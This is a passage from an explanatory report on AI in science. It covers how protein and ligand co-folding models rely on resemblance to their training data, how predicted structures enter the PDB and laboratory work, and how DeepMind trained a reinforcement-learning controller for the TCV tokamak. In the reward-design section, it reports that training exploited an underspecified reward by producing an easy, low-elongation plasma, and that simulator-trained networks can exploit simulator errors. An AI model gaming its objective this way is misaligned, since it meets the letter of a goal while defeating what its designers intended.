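The failures most likely come from the inputs. When a few residues change, a database search returns the same relatives and templates as before, so most of what the network receives still describes the normal protein. The programs also cannot report that a ligand doesn't bind. They must place it somewhere, though they could place it elsewhere on the surface or lower their confidence. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends this kind of test to whole proteins,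 replacing between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 sequences with disruptive ones. It also reports predicted structures that stay the same when, physically, they should change.

### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

Altered proteins are artificial, and a drug developer may never need one. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore measured recall on natural test cases. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that the PDB released after September 2021, the training cut-off of the four programs they tested. For each complex they found the most similar one in the training data, where

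similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligands

Pocket coverage is the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common. Ligand overlap measures how closely the ligands' shapes and chemical features match once they are in place. If a training complex covers 80% of the pocket and its ligand overlaps by 0.6, the similarity is 80 × 0.6 = 48 out of 100. A prediction counted as successful if the ligand was within 2 Å of its experimental position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were also accurate.

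For all four programs, including AlphaFold 3, success rose steadily with similarity to the training data. To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, the researchers also ran a conventional docking program, which places ligands using approximate physical forces. Given the experimental shape of the pocket, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity. The co-folding programs usually found the right pocket and modelled it well, so the proteins were not the main obstacle. The programs struggled to place a ligand in a way they had not encountered before, even in a familiar pocket.

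The most telling comparison used hardly any modelling. The researchers took the ligand from the most similar training complex, laid the new ligand over it, and adjusted the result slightly to avoid clashes. When similarity was high, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, at least when they counted only the ligand's position. The procedure assumes that someone has already picked the best complex to copy, so it is not a practical alternative, but it does show how accurate a program could be by copying.

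These results also make an earlier success look less convincing. Masters and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å on PoseBusters, a widely used test of ligand placement. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that test had a similarity above 50 to the training data.

Given enough varied examples, the co-folding programs also learn something that carries over to unfamiliar complexes. They did better on these when the ligand was a common type, such as a relative of an amino acid or nucleotide, which the PDB shows in many different pockets. But most drug-like molecules appear in only a few structures. Škrinjar and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2, by contrast, with generalising to proteins without relatives of known structure. Evolution has produced billions of sequences that give clues to protein folds, but nothing comparable for synthetic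 drugs.

### Newer models

More training data has not removed the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, but Škrinjar and colleagues found it no better on unfamiliar complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares newer programs on 90 ligands from the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses, with similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 26, ESMFold2 on 25, Protenix on 19 and OpenDDE on 14. An add-on introduced in the paper raised OpenDDE to 22 but took no program past 26. With only 90 ligands, a gap of a few cases means little, but every program failed on more than two thirds of them.

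Isomorphic Labs' own system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the benchmark's hardest category. Its architecture is largely unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain comes from better physics, more data or something else.

*MIRAGE (2026)* finds that co-folding models predict how strongly a ligand binds more accurately when their training data covered the protein's family well, while similarity between ligands made no significant difference. A test set with novel ligands but familiar proteins would therefore overstate how well the models predict binding strength for new drug targets.

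Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the probabilities in Boltz-2 directly. A diffusion model generates each shape with some probability, which researchers can compare with how often the real protein takes that shape. The difficulty is that a shape with a chance of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 runs to appear once. Hasyim's method, borrowed from molecular simulation, keeps the early part of one noise-removal run and slightly changes the random numbers in the rest. It then accepts the new structure with probability

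min( 1, exp[ V(old) − V(new) ] )

V is a penalty that grows for shapes the calculation has already sampled often, so it pushes the calculation towards rare ones. Since the penalty is known at every step, the calculation can correct for it afterwards and recover Boltz-2's original probabilities.

In experiments, chignolin, an artificial protein of ten residues, is unfolded about 45% of the time. Boltz-2 found the right fold but predicted that the protein would be unfolded only 0.0025% of the time. EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that helps to build other proteins, opens up when it carries the small molecule GDP, but Boltz-2 gave the open form a chance of 0.0009%.

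Other findings fit learned physics better. Boltz-2 placed a compound in the main pocket of the enzyme p38α when no other drug was present, and in a second pocket when another drug occupied the main one. Crystal structures show the same arrangement, though both were in the training data. For EF-Tu with nothing bound, Boltz-2 generated a half-open shape that has no counterpart in its training data. One standard set of force calculations put an energy minimum at this shape, but another did not. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorised crystal structures. Its most consistent error is in the balance between shapes, which the formula at the start of this section describes.

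### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a predictor. *Structure, Not Sequence (2026)* does this for ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a large network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature that is active only in certain situations is easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

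The study examines ESMFold's folding trunk, the part that corresponds to AlphaFold's Evoformer. It finds that the numbers for single residues mostly carry information from the language model, while the trunk computes geometry in the table of residue pairs. This supports the view that the trunk calculates spatial relationships instead of passing on a finished shape. But a network could use the same table to work out a new shape or to rebuild a stored one. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find a feature that tracks energy, or one that responds to a particular training structure.

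### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, extend this to systems such as AlphaFold 2. A network contains no sentences that could be true, so they speak of accurate representation, in the way that a map can be accurate. Their argument runs:

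- A system that accurately represents its target is likely to succeed.
- A system that does not is unlikely to succeed.
- Therefore, a system that succeeds probably represents its target accurately.

The conclusion doesn't follow if accurate systems are very rare, because most successes would then be flukes. The philosophers deal with this by adding the share of all such systems that succeed, which people can observe. Let a be the chance that an accurate system succeeds, b the chance that an inaccurate one does, and s the overall share of successes. Then

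share of accurate systems = (s − b) / (a − b)

chance that a successful system is accurate = a × (share of accurate systems) / s

In their example, a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and s is 0.3. A quarter of the systems are then accurate, and a successful system has a 75% chance of being accurate.

The evidence for recall weakens the premise that inaccurate systems are unlikely to succeed. If b is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same formulas give 43%, and the conclusion no longer holds. The copied ligands in Runs N' Poses show how b can rise. The copying procedure represents almost nothing about the forces between a protein and a drug, but it often succeeds when the test resembles the training data.

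Rowbottom and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 does not merely memorise, because it forms a structural hypothesis early and then refines it. The protein RfaH is a difficult case for this argument. Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold's first pass, working from the alignment, gave RfaH's end section its sheet form, and that later passes changed it to the helical form. The refinement therefore moved the prediction towards the structure that AlphaFold had probably memorised.

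The argument also depends on what the network is supposed to represent. A stored structure represents one protein accurately, but not the rule that connects sequences to structures. Rowbottom and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always obvious what a network has learned to represent. For new folds, AlphaFold 2 had nothing similar to copy, so it remains plausible that an inaccurate system would be unlikely to succeed. Its success there is good evidence that it represents how sequences and alignments constrain a protein's shape. But AlphaFold 2 does no better than chance at choosing the more stable of two folds. If a system that represented free energies accurately would probably succeed at this, the failure is evidence that AlphaFold 2 does not represent them accurately.

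## How do predicted structures enter the scientific record and the laboratory?

A wrong prediction looks as plausible as a measured structure, so biologists need to know whether the structure they are using was predicted or measured. The databases help by controlling what enters the PDB and labelling everything else.

### Two kinds of record

The PDB once held computed models too, but moved them to a separate location on 1 July 2002, according to RCSB PDB's *Help*. According to wwPDB's *2006 News* (2006), the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the international partnership that has run the archive since 2003, stopped accepting new models on 15 October 2006 on the advice of a group of structural and computational biologists. wwPDB's current policy (2025) limits the PDB to coordinates "substantially determined by experimental measurements on actual sample specimens". Depositors must also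 submit the data behind a structure. Since September 2016, this has included the map for structures determined by electron microscopy.

The word "substantially" allows depositors to use predictions, as long as measurements of the molecule constrain the final structure. wwPDB accepts integrative structures, which combine several kinds of evidence and can include earlier models, if they rest at least partly on experimental data and the depositors supply their starting models. A crystallographer may also begin with an AlphaFold prediction, fit it to the experimental data, and deposit the resulting structure.

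RCSB.org, the American partner's website, has shown more than a million computed models alongside the experimental structures since 2022. It marks experimental structures with a laboratory flask on dark blue and computed ones with a computer screen on cyan (Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues, 2022, *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*). A search returns only experimental structures unless the user switches on computed models. The labels are important because about 99% of the site's users are not structural biologists. Burley and colleagues advise using the experimental structure whenever there is one.

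The AlphaFold Database, which Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI run, holds over 260 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. That is about a thousand for every structure in the PDB. An entry requires only a suitable protein sequence, and its accuracy information comes from AlphaFold's own confidence scores.

### A prediction that the data can reject

Molecular replacement, which solved the stubborn receptor at CASP14, contains a strong check on the prediction. A crystallographer who starts from AlphaFold first removes the parts of the prediction with a low pLDDT, and separates two domains if the PAE shows that their arrangement is uncertain. Once a program has placed the model in the crystal, the crystallographer corrects it against the electron density map over several rounds. The final check compares the model with measurements that played no part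 in the fitting. It uses a measure of disagreement called the R-factor:

R = Σ | F_obs − F_calc | / Σ F_obs

F_obs is the measured strength of a scattered wave, F_calc is the strength calculated from the model, and the sums run over all the spots. If four waves have measured strengths of 100, 80, 60 and 40, and the model gives 90, 85, 50 and 45, the absolute differences add up to 30 and R is 30/280, or about 0.11. A random arrangement of atoms has an R of about 0.59, while good protein structures usually have an R between 0.2 and 0.25.

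Repeated fitting can lower R even when the model is wrong. Crystallographers therefore set aside 5–10% of the spots before fitting and calculate R-free, the R value for those spots alone. This resembles testing a network on proteins outside its training data.

If a prediction is badly wrong, the program usually finds no convincing position for it in the crystal, or R-free stays high however much the crystallographer adjusts the model. A poor crystal, or a protein that has a different shape in the crystal, can cause the same failure. A successful fit is good evidence for the overall fold but weaker evidence for details, because every atom contributes to every diffraction spot, so one misplaced side chain hardly changes R-free. The electron density map can reveal the misplaced side chain, but its phases come partly from the model, so the map may repeat the error.

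Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement generally needed an experimental structure of a relative, a protein sharing at least 30% of the target's sequence. The economists Hill and Stein measured how this changed in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Until mid-2021, crystallographers used the method about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with such a relative than for proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. By then, among molecular-replacement structures that reported their starting model, more than half of those without a solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

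Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, checked whether this lowered quality. About a fifth of the structures that laboratories deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. Their R-free values were worse on average, but so was the resolution of their X-ray data, which depends mainly on the crystal. At equal resolution, the difference in R-free disappeared. The resolution was probably worse because researchers turn to AlphaFold for difficult proteins.

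### Predictions without that check

Other laboratories use a prediction to decide what to do next, without measuring the structure. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's group, for example, knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led the group to propose that it and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer. Hill and Stein report that further experiments supported the idea, which the group published in 2024. Because the experiments tested the proposed complex, the conclusion no longer depended on the prediction being right in every detail.

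Structural biologists also use predictions to choose which piece of a protein to produce, since a compact domain is more likely to crystallise than one with loose ends. They test the choice by checking whether the piece is usable. If it isn't, they lose time but learn little about the prediction.

Laboratory tests check a predicted structure less completely when it is used to search for drugs. A program fits a large collection of compounds into the protein's pocket and ranks them, and chemists then test the top-ranked ones for binding. Suppose the program ranks a million compounds and the chemists test 100. If ten bind, the search has succeeded, whether or not the predicted pocket was accurate. If none bind, the pocket, the ranking program or the collection could be at fault. The other 999,900 compounds are never tested, so nobody notices if an error in the pocket ruled out a good drug.

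Errors of an ångström or two matter when fitting a drug to a protein. Terwilliger and colleagues found that about a tenth of the residues AlphaFold predicts with the highest confidence are more than 2 Å out of place. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, an editorial by Read, Baker and colleagues for three crystallography journals, cites evidence that drug-fitting programs do worse with predicted structures than with experimental ones.

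Some researchers now use experimental data to guide the prediction itself. A team at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and its partners developed a way to do this with AlphaFold, partly because AlphaFold tends to give a single shape for a protein that has several, according to ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026). Data used to guide a prediction can't also test it independently, so researchers also need to hold some measurements back, as in R-free.

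### What happened to research after 2021

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 protein structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after the AlphaFold Database opened in July 2021. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of that period came from data collected after the opening, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Read and colleagues had heard that some reviewers of grants and papers thought AlphaFold had made experimental structural biology redundant, but the steady deposits suggest that laboratories did not agree. Hill and Stein caution that scientists may keep doing the work they trained for even when it is no longer the most useful.

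In *AI in Science*, written for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) used citations to identify researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, then compared them with other structural biologists. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared 530,495 proteins by the share of each chain that AlphaFold predicts with confidence. Sun and colleagues tracked the share of projects on novel proteins, meaning those with no earlier structure in their group of similar (70% identical) sequences.

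| Study | Experimental structures | Choice of proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | No change in the total | Hardly any shift towards proteins AlphaFold predicts badly |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45–49% higher rate among those building on AlphaFold 2 | More unusual structures, at lower resolution |
| Mohnen and Gans | 41% rise for fully covered proteins, 64% for follow-up structures | No rise in first structures, and fewer new folds |
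| Sun and colleagues | Not the main question | A long decline in novel proteins stopped |

The figures for the number of structures are compatible. Mohnen and Gans estimate a rise for well-predicted proteins relative to others, which can happen while the total stays flat if laboratories switch from other proteins to well-predicted ones. The 45–49% figure is the weakest evidence of cause, because productive laboratories may take up new tools sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and that citations overstate day-to-day use. Google DeepMind supported their study, but the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

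It is still uncertain whether AlphaFold has widened the range of proteins that laboratories measure, because the findings on new proteins are hard to reconcile. According to Sun and colleagues, the share of novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and then levelled off, leaving it 4.4 points above the old trend by late 2024. Mohnen and Gans find that first structures moved closer to proteins that laboratories had already solved. Both could be partly right, since a protein with no structure in its 70% group may still have a more distant solved relative. But Sun and colleagues find the change mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, and Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures for those proteins. The 4.4-point estimate also assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line.

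The evidence of a shift is stronger for research that uses structures without determining them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, for which a prediction added little, with proteins that did not. Solved proteins already attracted many times more papers, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates. If yearly papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100, and those on unsolved proteins from 100 to 134, the relative increase would be 1.34 / 1.10 − 1, or about 22%. Their actual estimates, which cover 546,646 proteins, range from 16% to 25% depending on how they count papers about several proteins, and reach 35–40% for 2024 alone. By that year, papers on previously unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which makes AlphaFold a more likely cause than some other event of 2021. However, the method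 can't separate new research from research that moved away from solved proteins.

Hill and Stein found no such increase in published laboratory tests of small molecules against the previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that chemists need to know what a protein does in a disease before its structure becomes useful to them. The Innovation Growth Lab study also found modest effects on output. Researchers building on AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories building on it published 5.1% more. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) advises caution with the word "revolution".

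### When predictions become training data

Developers already train models on predicted structures. AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own confident predictions, and AlphaFold 3 learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions to draw disordered regions as ribbons. This makes errors harder to spot. If AlphaFold confidently gives a family of proteins the wrong shape, a model trained on those predictions will probably repeat the error, and the two models' agreement will look like confirmation.

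The PDB accepts only structures constrained by measurements, which keeps pure predictions out of the data used to train and test new models. Some predicted detail can still get in through molecular replacement, which can use an AlphaFold prediction as its starting model. Where the X-ray data are weak, atoms may stay roughly where AlphaFold put them, and the resulting entry counts as experimental. A later model that trains on the entry then learns partly from AlphaFold's output, and a test that uses it as the answer partly measures agreement with AlphaFold. This is most likely for proteins without solved relatives, which are also the most useful for training a new model. Sun and colleagues report similar R-free values, which suggests that the structures are no worse overall, but R-free is too coarse to detect a few side chains left where AlphaFold put them. Most crystallographers who use molecular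 replacement name their starting model in the PDB entry, so developers could leave many of these structures out of a test.

Predictions may also influence which structures scientists determine experimentally. Mohnen and Gans cite research showing that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose rare cases, and argue that scientists' choices could have a similar effect. In their data, AlphaFold led to more structures showing proteins in new shapes or with other molecules attached. Current models need such structures, given their failures with fold-switching proteins and unfamiliar drugs. But structures of new protein families and new folds became less common. Laboratories have little reason to correct this, because they get no credit for improving future models.

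### Upkeep after the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026, news came out that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, while others moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold database and prediction server stayed available. CASP co-founder Moult was not surprised, since DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had passed that test.

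In September 2026 EMBL-EBI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and several academic groups added predicted complexes from 2,812 sets of viral proteins to the database. These were 5,279 pairs of different proteins and 2,749 pairs of identical ones, and another laboratory's collection supplied 4,681 more pairs of identical proteins. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI had originally left out viral proteins for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. EMBL-EBI describes the new complexes as high-confidence, but the confidence scores come from AlphaFold 2 and its version for complexes, and predictions of complexes have been less reliable than those of single chains.

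Keeping the predictions online is much easier than improving them. EMBL-EBI plans to add structures for newly discovered sequences, and outside groups can help because AlphaFold 2's code is public. EMBL-EBI has announced no plan to recompute older entries with a more accurate model, which would be a far larger job. The licence lets anyone copy and reuse the predictions, even commercially, so another institute could host them if Google DeepMind or EMBL-EBI withdrew. The AlphaFold Server is more vulnerable because it depends on Google continuing to run it.

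## How does a learned controller hold a plasma in place?

Unlike AlphaFold, which learned from measured structures, the plasma controller learned in a simulator, which had to contain the physics of the problem. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center simulated, and later controlled, the centre's TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable).

### The magnetic control problem

A tokamak's strongest field runs the long way round the ring. Large coils with a steady current produce it, and the controller does not change it. The controller adjusts the weaker poloidal field, which loops the short way round. Part of this field comes from the plasma's own current and part from coils that circle the machine horizontally. TCV has 19 control circuits to adjust the field. Two drive the plasma current, eight feed coils on the inner side of the ring, eight feed coils on the outer side, and one feeds a coil inside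 the vessel that makes fast vertical corrections.

The plasma current comes from transformer action. The plasma acts as the secondary winding, and a changing current in a central coil drives it. Walker, De Vries and colleagues, in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control*, give a simplified equation:

M · dI_c/dt + L · dI_p/dt + R_p · I_p = 0

I_c and I_p are the currents in the coil and the plasma, M measures how strongly the two influence each other, L is the plasma's own inductance, and R_p is its resistance. Keeping I_p constant requires dI_c/dt = −R_p · I_p / M, so the coil current must keep changing throughout the experiment.

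The plasma also pushes outwards, partly because of its pressure, like the air in a tyre, and partly because a ring of current tends to expand. A vertical magnetic field pushes it back. The pressure varies during an experiment, so the controller has to keep adjusting this field.

Keeping a tall plasma at the right height is harder because coils can only stretch it by pulling on it from above and below. De Tommasi's *Plasma magnetic control in tokamak devices* illustrates this with three rings of current. Two fixed rings, one above the other, represent the coils, and a ring between them represents the plasma. If the fixed rings carry current in the opposite direction to the plasma's, they repel it, so it stays round and returns to the middle after a disturbance. If all three currents run the same way, the fixed rings attract the plasma and stretch it, but the middle becomes an unstable balance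 point.

A rough calculation shows why. We can treat the rings as straight wires, whose attraction is proportional to 1/distance, and place the plasma 1 metre from each, where the two pulls cancel. If the plasma rises by 1 centimetre, the upper pull becomes 1/0.99 = 1.010 and the lower one 1/1.01 = 0.990, so the net upward pull is 0.02. At 2 centimetres it is 0.04. The net force grows in proportion to the displacement and points away from the middle.

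The plasma would hit the vessel wall almost at once if the metal did not slow it down. When the plasma moves, it changes the magnetic field in the wall, which induces currents that push the plasma back. These currents fade because the wall has electrical resistance, so the plasma still drifts away about as fast as they decay. According to De Tommasi, no feedback system could stabilise the plasma without this delay. But the wall also slows down the corrections, because the field from any coil outside it has to pass through the metal first. Freidberg, Cerfon and Lee (2015), in *Tokamak elongation*, therefore measure the difficulty of control by the product of the instability's growth rate and the time the field takes to get through the wall.

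A small displacement z₀ grows as

z(t) = z₀ · e^(γt)

where γ is the growth rate. At 1.4 kHz, the growth rate of the tall TCV plasma mentioned earlier, the displacement doubles in ln 2 / γ = 0.693 / 1,400 seconds, or about half a millisecond. A controller that acts 10,000 times a second gets five steps in that time. Without any correction, a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in about 3.3 milliseconds, or 33 steps. Even a measurement that is one step old is a problem, because the displacement has grown by 15% since. A less elongated plasma is far easier to control. At the growth rate of 150 per second in the team's basic test, doubling takes 4.6 milliseconds, or 46 steps.

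If the controller doesn't correct the plasma's position quickly enough, the experiment ends. The plasma drifts into the wall and subjects the structures inside the vessel to large heat loads and forces (*On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, 2026).

The controller must also give the plasma the right shape. The plasma's edge is the outermost surface whose magnetic field lines never meet the wall. Physicists often make this edge cross itself at an X-point, where the poloidal field is zero, because the field lines beyond this point carry escaping particles to a part of the wall built to receive them. No sensor measures the edge directly, so TCV's controller works from 92 magnetic measurements: 34 from wire loops, 38 from small field probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference between the currents in two of the coils.

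### The conventional design

Conventional control starts from a calculation. Before the experiment, engineers work out which coil currents should produce the desired plasma at each moment. These feedforward currents would be enough if the calculation were perfect and nothing disturbed the plasma. Feedback loops correct the rest. Each compares a measured quantity with its target and turns the error e into a voltage, usually by a rule called PID control:

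voltage = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small but persistent error produces a growing correction until the error disappears. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps the motion. Engineers choose the three constants, called gains, that weight the terms.

Walker and colleagues describe three layers of control loops on TCV. The fastest runs at 50 kHz and drives the coil inside the vessel to stop vertical motion. A 10 kHz layer controls the plasma's current and position, as well as the coil currents. The outermost layer runs at 1 kHz and corrects the plasma's shape. It relies on a program that estimates the shape during the experiment by looking for the plasma that best fits the magnetic measurements.

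The loops share coils, so a correction to the shape can disturb the position. Engineers choose combinations of coils that interfere with one another as little as possible. They usually work from a linear model, which treats the plasma's response as proportional to small changes in the coil currents. Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, describe this as one of the most common approaches to magnetic control. Because a linear model is accurate only near the plasma state it was calculated for, a design for one shape may need new gains, or much more work, for another.

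Control theorists have proposed more sophisticated methods, but Walker and colleagues report that tokamaks still mostly run on individual PID loops. Operators say that when an advanced controller misbehaves, only someone with detailed knowledge of control theory can fix it. With a PID loop, they can usually see which gain to change. Replacing all the loops with a neural network gives up this advantage.

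### Turning objectives into a reward

Degrave and colleagues started from targets that may change over time, such as a plasma current, 32 points on the desired outline and the positions of any X-points.

At every step, the training program compares the simulated plasma with each target and converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by members of the same team, give a formula that amounts to

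score = 2 / (1 + 19^u), with u = (error − good) / (bad − good)

and cap the result at 1. An error equal to "good" scores 1, and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. The original settings for the distance between the plasma's edge and its target were 0.5 centimetres for good and 5 centimetres for bad. An edge 1.4 centimetres off has u = 0.2 and scores 0.71.

The program then combines the scores q₁, q₂ and so on into a single reward. One formula the team used is

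reward = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ · e^(α·qᵢ) / Σ wᵢ · e^(α·qᵢ)

The weights wᵢ set how much each objective matters, and a negative α gives the worst score the most influence. Two equally weighted objectives with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.55, but with α = −5 the reward is only 0.22. Raising the lower score to 0.3 lifts the reward to 0.33, while raising the higher one to 1 leaves it almost unchanged. A network therefore can't get a high reward by controlling the current perfectly and neglecting the shape.

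Choosing the settings takes judgement. If "bad" is too strict, an untrained network scores almost nothing whatever it does, so its scores don't show which changes would help. If it is too loose, the last few millimetres of accuracy hardly affect the reward. Felici (2022) acknowledges in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team needed some trial and error before one reward function worked in most cases.

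A reward also allows solutions that its designers did not ask for. When Degrave and colleagues specified only the plasma's position and current, training produced a plasma with low elongation, which has no vertical instability to control.

### The simulator

DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) explains why the controller could not be trained on the TCV tokamak itself. TCV can sustain a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down. Running day and night, it would produce less than five minutes of plasma every 24 hours. The team therefore trained the controller in FGE, a simulator from the Swiss Plasma Center.

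FGE relies on the plasma being extremely light. Any imbalance of forces would move it almost instantly, so on the timescales that matter to the controller, the forces are always nearly in balance: at every point, the magnetic force cancels the push from the plasma's pressure. In a ring-shaped machine, this condition becomes the Grad–Shafranov equation:

R · ∂/∂R [ (1/R) · ∂ψ/∂R ] + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −μ₀ · R² · dp/dψ − F · dF/dψ

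- R is the distance from the machine's central axis, and Z is the height.
- ψ is the poloidal flux at each point, which measures how much poloidal field passes through a horizontal disc reaching from the axis to that point. Field lines stay on surfaces of constant ψ, so a map of ψ gives the plasma's shape.
- p is the plasma's pressure, which depends only on ψ.
- F is R times the strength of the field that runs the long way round the ring, and it too depends only on ψ inside the plasma.
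- μ₀ is a constant of nature that relates electric currents to the magnetic fields they produce.

The left side is proportional to the current flowing round the ring at each point, and the right side gives the value required for the forces to balance. The current and ψ depend on each other, so a program has to search for a map of ψ that is consistent with itself and with the currents in all the coils. The plasma's edge is part of the solution because it is the last closed contour on the map.

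The equation describes a plasma at one instant, and circuit equations describe how the currents change over time. For each coil, the voltage from the power supply has to equal the voltage needed to overcome the coil's resistance plus the voltages induced by changing currents. The same rule applies to the metal vessel, which has no power supply, and the plasma's total current follows an equation like the transformer equation above. At each step, FGE uses the applied voltages to update the currents, finds the balanced plasma for those currents, and calculates what TCV's sensors would read. FGE takes five such steps for every decision by the network.

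The equation does not determine p and F, so FGE uses simple curves for them, fitted to the plasma current and two other numbers, β_p (the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure) and q_A (which sets how strongly the current concentrates in the centre). FGE does not calculate how heat moves through the plasma, which is much harder to predict. This omission is reasonable for a controller that only has to hold a shape, because heat affects the shape mainly through the pressure.

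Even this reduced model is slow. According to Tracey and colleagues, simulating one second of plasma takes about five hours on one processor core. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, which at that speed would simulate about 24,000 seconds of plasma a day. Training generally took one to three days.

### The actor and the critic

The training aims for the control policy π* that earns the most reward over a whole run:

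π* = arg max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the simulation. The discount γ (unrelated to the growth rate) was 0.99, so later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps (10 milliseconds) ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Ten milliseconds is much longer than the half-millisecond in which the least stable plasma doubles its displacement, so the training takes account of a loss of control well before it happens.

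Rewards alone do not show which voltages deserve the credit. If the plasma hits the wall, the mistake may have happened 50 steps earlier. The team therefore trained two networks together, in what researchers call an actor-critic method. The actor is the control policy. The critic estimates Q, the total discounted reward to expect after applying a given set of voltages in a given situation. In the simplest version of such training, the critic's estimate has to agree with what happens one step later:

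Q(now) ≈ r + 0.99 · Q(next)

Suppose the critic estimates 75 for the current step. If the reward is 0.8 and the critic estimates 70 for the next step, the total should have been 0.8 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.1, so the training program lowers the critic's estimate for the current step towards 70.1.

The algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), uses these estimates to improve the actor. During training, the actor outputs a mean and a spread for each coil's voltage. For each situation, MPO draws several sets of voltages at random from these distributions, and the critic rates each set. MPO then gives each set a weight proportional to e^(Q/η), where Q is the rating and η controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-rated sets. With η = 1 and ratings of 10, 9 and 7, the weights are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program adjusts the actor to make the heavily weighted voltages more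 likely, but limits how far the policy can change in one update, because a critic that is still learning can be badly wrong. It also stores simulated experience and reuses it, because the simulator is slow.

TCV's control system works in cycles of 100 microseconds and uses half of each for signal processing and logging, so the actor has 50 microseconds to finish its calculation. The team gave it 266,280 parameters, few enough to fit in the processor's fast built-in memory. The critic never runs on the control system, so it could be larger, with 718,337 parameters.

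The critic's memory mattered more than its size. The critic contains a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. This helps because one set of measurements does not fully describe the situation: the readings are slightly out of date, some voltages have not yet taken effect, and nobody measures the currents in the vessel wall. When Degrave and colleagues replaced the critic with a network like the actor, which has no memory, training worked notably worse, and enlarging that network to 3.4 million parameters did not close the gap. The actor still benefits from the critic's memory because it learns from the critic's ratings.

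The sources differ on what the critic received. Felici's slides show it receiving the complete state of the simulator, including quantities that no sensor measures. The published paper describes it as inferring the state from the measurements, and mentions giving it extra information only as a future improvement. The paper is more detailed and probably the better guide to the 2022 experiments.

### From the simulator to the machine

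A network trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors and fail on the real machine. Degrave and colleagues credit several measures with preventing this.

The team built the flaws of the real equipment into the simulation. FGE's readings reach the network late and with random noise, in amounts the team estimated from TCV data. The simulated power supplies also respond late, and their voltage has one constant error and another that changes from run to run. Without the delays, the network might learn corrections that come too late on TCV and make the plasma swing more widely.

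They also varied the plasma's resistance, β_p and q_A. Nobody knows these values in advance, so the program drew new ones at the start of each simulated run, within ranges based on past experiments. The network never received the values, so it had to find voltages that worked across the whole range by responding to the measurements instead of repeating a fixed sequence. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) are still studying how well such policies cope with faulty measurements and altered plasma physics, so far only in simulation.

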